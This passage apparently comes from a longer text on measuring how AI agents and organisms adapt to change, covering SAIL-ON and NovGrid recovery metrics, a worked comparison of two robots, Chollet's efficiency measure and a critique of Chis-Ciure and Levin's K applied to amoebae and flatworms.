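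*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes how the testers limited adaptation. An agent gets a series of problems and can attempt each one only once. A change occurs at a point the agent doesn't know in advance and lasts for the rest of the series. The agent can learn throughout the series, but the testers return it to its original state before the next one, because otherwise later series would measure how well it remembered the change. A good conventional agent, with no special method for dealing with change, attempts the same problems as a baseline.

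### Measuring a recovery

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proposes four measures and tests them on an agent in a small grid with two keys and a locked door. The agent trained for 500,000 steps with one key that opened the door, after which only the other key worked. Scores are average rewards, and an agent that moved at random scored zero.

- *Resilience* is how far the agent outscores a random one straight after the change, before it adapts. The result was 0.05.
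- *One-shot performance* is its score after one further attempt, which was 0.22.
- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps it takes to level off, about 300,000.
- *Asymptotic performance* is how far above random it ends up. It reached about 0.8, lower than before the change.

The agent had no special way of adapting and simply carried on with its ordinary training.

These measures work best when the change causes performance to fall. In an example from *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never find this out. Its score then stays the same, so there is no drop to measure, but its regret rises because it isn't using the shorter route across the lava.

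Changes that make a task easier or harder also complicate comparisons with the old score. SAIL-ON used two kinds of measure. *Novelty reaction performance* is the agent's score after the change divided by the baseline's score before it. *Performance task improvement* compares the two after the change:

PTI = agent's score / (agent's score + baseline's score)

A PTI of 0.5 means they did equally well. Testers can calculate it for all the problems after the change, or for only the first or last 10 per cent.

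Pinto and colleagues give examples from Angry Birds that show why the second kind is needed. They use an earlier version of novelty reaction performance, in which 0.5 means that the agent matched the baseline's old score (in the 2025 version, 1 means this). After a change that made high scores easier to get, one agent did slightly worse than the baseline agents under the same conditions, even though its score of 0.52 suggested full recovery. Another agent scored only 0.12 after a change that made the game much harder, but towards the end of the series it was far ahead of the baseline, with 0.74 on a measure like PTI. Its score didn't improve during the series, so it had either adapted almost at once or never needed to.

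How well an agent performs after one change is also a poor guide to how well it will perform after another. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports SAIL-ON results for an agent that plays Monopoly. Before any change, the agent won 76 per cent of its games and the best competitor won 64 per cent. After one change, the agent won 94 per cent and the best competitor 69 per cent. After another, the agent won 29 per cent and the best competitor 43 per cent.

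SAIL-ON also tested whether agents could detect a change and describe it. Holder and colleagues report that agents' success after a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it, and that describing it did not significantly help them adapt. Some agents coped because their methods did not rely on what had changed.

### Two robots

Suppose two delivery robots each succeed in 90 per cent of trials until the same wheel jams on both. Robot A drops to 60 per cent and recovers to 85 per cent in 20 trials. Robot B drops to 30 per cent and recovers to 88 per cent in 200 trials. Each improves at a steady rate and then stays level.

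| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial drop | 30 points | 60 points | A |
| Trials until it levels off | 20 | 200 | A |
| Trials to reach 85% | 20 | about 190 | A |
| Trials to reach 88% | never | 200 | B |
| Final level | 85% | 88% | B |
| Share of the drop regained | 83% | 97% | B |
| Successes lost in 200 trials | 12.5 | 62 | A |
| Successes lost in 5,000 trials | 252.5 | 158 | B |

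The last two rows show *total loss*, which is the area between the old success rate and the new one. Robot A's shortfall shrinks from 30 points to 5 over its first 20 trials, averaging 17.5 points, so it loses 3.5 successes in that period. After that it loses one success in every 20 trials. Robot B's shortfall averages 31 points over its first 200 trials, so it loses 62 successes, and then one in every 50 trials. After 1,850 trials, both robots have lost 95 successes.

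Robot A is the better choice if a mechanic will replace the wheel tomorrow, but Robot B is better if the robot will be on its own for years. This assumes that Robot B survives its early failures, since it can't benefit from a high final level if it is destroyed before reaching it.

The share of the drop regained is the least useful of these measures, because when two robots recover to the same level, the one whose performance dropped further gets the higher score. A robot that dropped to zero and then recovered to 88 per cent would score 98 per cent, slightly more than Robot B.

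The length of the test can also affect which robot scores better. After 100 trials Robot B succeeds only 59 per cent of the time, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that it had barely recovered. In a 200-trial test, SAIL-ON's rule of averaging the last 10 per cent of trials would give both robots about 85 per cent, because Robot B is still improving during those trials. Even once both have levelled off, chance can easily obscure a three-point gap, so a tester needs about 1,000 trials of each robot to be reasonably confident that 88 per cent is really better than 85.

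### Counting what a system already knows

Robot A may have recovered faster because its engineers gave it a detailed model of its wheels. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a measure that takes this into account. It defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gets from its prior knowledge and experience. For each task, the measure is roughly

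skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that reaches the level only half the time gets about half the score.

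The remaining terms depend on H, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

- *Prior knowledge*, P, is the fraction of this program that the system's starting state already provides.
- *Experience*, E, adds up the useful information that each step of training offers and the system doesn't yet have, then divides the total by H(Sol).
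- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the fraction of the program that someone would still have to supply, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Suppose the shortest program for driving with a jammed wheel is 1,000 bits long, and two robots start with 600 of them, so P is 0.6. Each trial provides all the information a robot still lacks. A perfect learner learns the other 400 bits at once, so E is 0.4 and the denominator is 1. A slower learner learns half of what each trial provides, so its trials provide 400 bits, then 200, then 100 and so on, approaching a total of 800. Its E is nearly 0.8 and the denominator is nearly 1.4. If everything else is equal, the perfect learner scores about 1.4 times as much.

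If an engineer had written a complete routine for jammed wheels, GD would be close to zero. The robot would then score almost nothing however well it drove, because it would have nothing to work out.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real robot or animal. We don't know the shortest program for walking on three legs, and mathematicians have proved that no method can find H for every possible result. The size of a genome or neural network is a poor guide to P, which includes only information relevant to the task. Chollet considers it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that both can learn, at a fixed level of skill.

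A system's score also depends on when the tester starts counting its experience. If a test of a language model begins after training, everything useful the model learned in training counts as prior knowledge, but if the test includes training, that material counts as experience, along with whatever the model was slow to absorb. Evolution raises a similar problem for animals.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticises efficiency definitions for assuming too much about prior knowledge and computing resources, and notes that efficiency varies a lot between stages of learning. For example, Robot A gains 1.25 points per trial for 20 trials and then stops improving, while Robot B gains 0.29 points per trial for 200 trials. Comparing them at a fixed level of skill, as Chollet recommends, gives a clear answer, but the answer differs between 85 and 88 per cent.

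*ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions as a practical substitute for several measures, including time, computing and risk, since each action in a game can mean lost progress. Anyone can count the actions of both people and machines, but the count leaves out prior knowledge and any computing between actions.

### Comparing a search with chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure, K, avoids the need to calculate prior knowledge by comparing a system with a blind searcher. Suppose a system reaches its goal through a series of steps, and each step has a cost, such as time or energy. Let τ_blind be the average total cost for a searcher that chooses at random among the possible steps, and τ_agent the average total cost for the system itself. Then

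K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0. One that reaches the goal with a thousandth of the effort of a random search has a K of 3, and one that does worse than chance has a negative K. The logarithm keeps the values manageable, because a search can involve an enormous number of possible combinations.

Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the K values for independent stages of a search add up to the value for the whole search. This is true only if the savings multiply. Suppose a blind searcher needs 1,000 trials for each of two stages and an agent needs 10. Doing the stages one after the other takes the blind searcher 2,000 trials and the agent 20, so K is 2 for the whole search, the same as for each stage, whereas adding the two values would give 4.

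Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. The goal is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. A randomly wandering cell spreads out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so they estimate the cost of blind search as

τ_blind ≈ L² / D = 100² / 40 to 100² / 30 = 250 to 333 minutes

The baseline time is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The estimated time for an amoeba following the gradient is about 100 seconds. The ratio is 150 to 200, so K, its base-10 logarithm, is between 2.18 and 2.30.

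K depends slightly on the formula used for the random walk. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common version, L²/2D, lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The space in which the cell moves matters much more. These formulas describe the time a cell takes to drift 100 micrometres from its starting point, or to cross an enclosed strip of that length. On an endless line, the average time to reach one particular point is infinite, because some walks go the wrong way and take arbitrarily long to return.

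The 100 seconds also looks too short, since it implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute and these amoebae usually crawl at closer to 10. At the slower speed, the journey takes 600 seconds and K is about 1.4 or 1.5. The amoeba still does far better than a random walk in the same enclosed space, so the general conclusion holds, but K is not accurate to two decimal places.

### Testing the flatworm figure

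The second example is the flatworms that regrew their heads in barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin start from the roughly 2,700 gene transcripts whose activity differed in the new heads. They suppose that tolerance requires changes in ten of these at once, and that a blind searcher has to try every set of ten:

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
2. A worm without a head has about 100,000 stem cells, and each can try one combination per 30-hour division cycle. Trying them all takes 5.6 × 10²² cycles, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
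3. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
4. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the strong assumption that the blind searcher gets no feedback from partial success. It learns nothing from a set with nine of the right genes and one wrong one, like the robot that had to reset all ten of its switches together.

The following calculation isn't in Chis-Ciure and Levin's paper. It keeps their numbers of genes and cells but supposes that each gene's benefit is detectable by itself. A searcher can then look for the ten changes separately. Even if it tries all 2,700 genes for each of the ten, it needs only 27,000 trials. Shared among 100,000 cells, these fit into a single 30-hour cycle. The worms' 37 days are 888 hours, so

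K = log₁₀(30 / 888) ≈ −1.5

That one assumption changes K by nearly 23 orders of magnitude. Others have large effects too:

| Assumption about the blind search | K |
|---|---|
| Ten genes must change together (the published version) | 21 |
| Five genes must change together | 9 |
| Twenty genes must change together | 44 |
| Ten genes must change together, but one set in a million works | 15 |
| Ten genes must change, and each helps by itself | −1.5 |

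The negative value doesn't mean that flatworms do worse than chance, because the 37 days include losing the old head and growing a new one, which the blind searcher doesn't have to do. The calculation also assumes that cells can recognise a useful change within one cycle and share it with the rest of the worm. If the ten searches had to follow one another, they would take 300 hours and K would be about −0.5. None of these values measures the worm's abilities, because nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

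Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate this kind of objection. They write that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind searcher, and that using K requires researchers to state such assumptions openly. This reply is fair as far as it goes, because they published every number they used. Anyone can alter one and see how the result changes, which a vague claim that flatworms are clever wouldn't allow. But an assumption can be stated openly and still be wrong. They call 21 a minimal estimate based on a very conservative baseline, and the calculation above shows that the estimate isn't minimal and the baseline isn't very conservative.

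Researchers could narrow the range by switching on one gene at a time in ordinary worms, putting the worms in barium and recording how long their heads last. If several genes each delay the damage, a searcher could keep partial successes, and the −1.5 baseline would be more accurate. If no gene helps without the others, the published baseline would be more accurate. The earlier drug tests show that TRPM channels are necessary for tolerance, but not whether activating them would help by itself.

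For two systems with the same problem, the baseline doesn't matter at all. The difference between their K values is

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁)

Robot A reaches 85 per cent in 20 trials and Robot B in about 190, so Robot A's K is higher by almost exactly 1. This difference doesn't depend on how many trials a blind search would need, because that number cancels out. It only compares the two robots' trial counts on a logarithmic scale, but it is reliable.

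Researchers can also compare a system with the best possible search instead of the worst. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) does this for tasks in which a model has to discover hidden rules. It divides the theoretical minimum number of turns by the number the model used, and gives zero if the model fails. Suppose a puzzle takes at least 10 turns, an agent takes 20 and blind search takes 20,000. K is then 3, because the agent needed a thousandth of the turns that blind search did, but the ratio is only 0.5, because the agent took twice the minimum. Researchers can use this ratio only if they know the minimum, which they can work out for a designed puzzle but not for a flatworm adapting to barium, since nobody knows the fastest way for it to do so.

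### Comparing organisms with machines

The safest comparison is between two versions of the same system. Li and colleagues tested the same four-legged robot with and without estimates of its joint limits, so the body and the damage were identical in both conditions. Biologists can sometimes make the same kind of comparison with clones, as in the flatworm and water flea experiments.

Comparing a person with a machine is sound if both do the same task with the same feedback and are judged by the same standard of success. ARC-AGI-3 meets these conditions fairly well. It measures how many actions each needs in a new game, but not which learns more efficiently in Chollet's sense, because the person has had years of experience and the model has trained on much of the internet. Gamage and colleagues also tested people on their altered Angry Birds tasks and found that people adapted faster and did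 far better than 11 artificial agents. Those agents were hand-written programs, small learning systems and one that acted at random, so the gap shows little about the models of late 2026.

Comparing scores from different tasks is much less sound. Chis-Ciure and Levin want K to put amoebae, flatworms and the vertebrate brain on one scale, but the amoeba's 2 and the flatworm's 21 come from unrelated searches with separately chosen baselines. The gap of 19 orders of magnitude therefore can't show that flatworms are more intelligent than amoebae. They acknowledge that even for one patch of brain tissue, a random walk could go through connection strengths, firing rates or sequences of nerve impulses, and each choice would give a different K. The persistence and plasticity scores of bacteria and people have the same problem.

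Some comparisons across bodies can still work if each system serves as its own standard. An experimenter could remove one leg from an insect and one from a six-legged robot like Cully's, then record what fraction of its old speed each regains and how many steps that takes. This would compare their recovery fairly but not their OOD generalisation, because insects have been losing legs throughout their evolution, whereas the computer that prepared the robot's gaits had simulated only an intact body. A fair test of OOD generalisation would need a change that is new to both, such as a small motor that pushes one leg sideways at every step.
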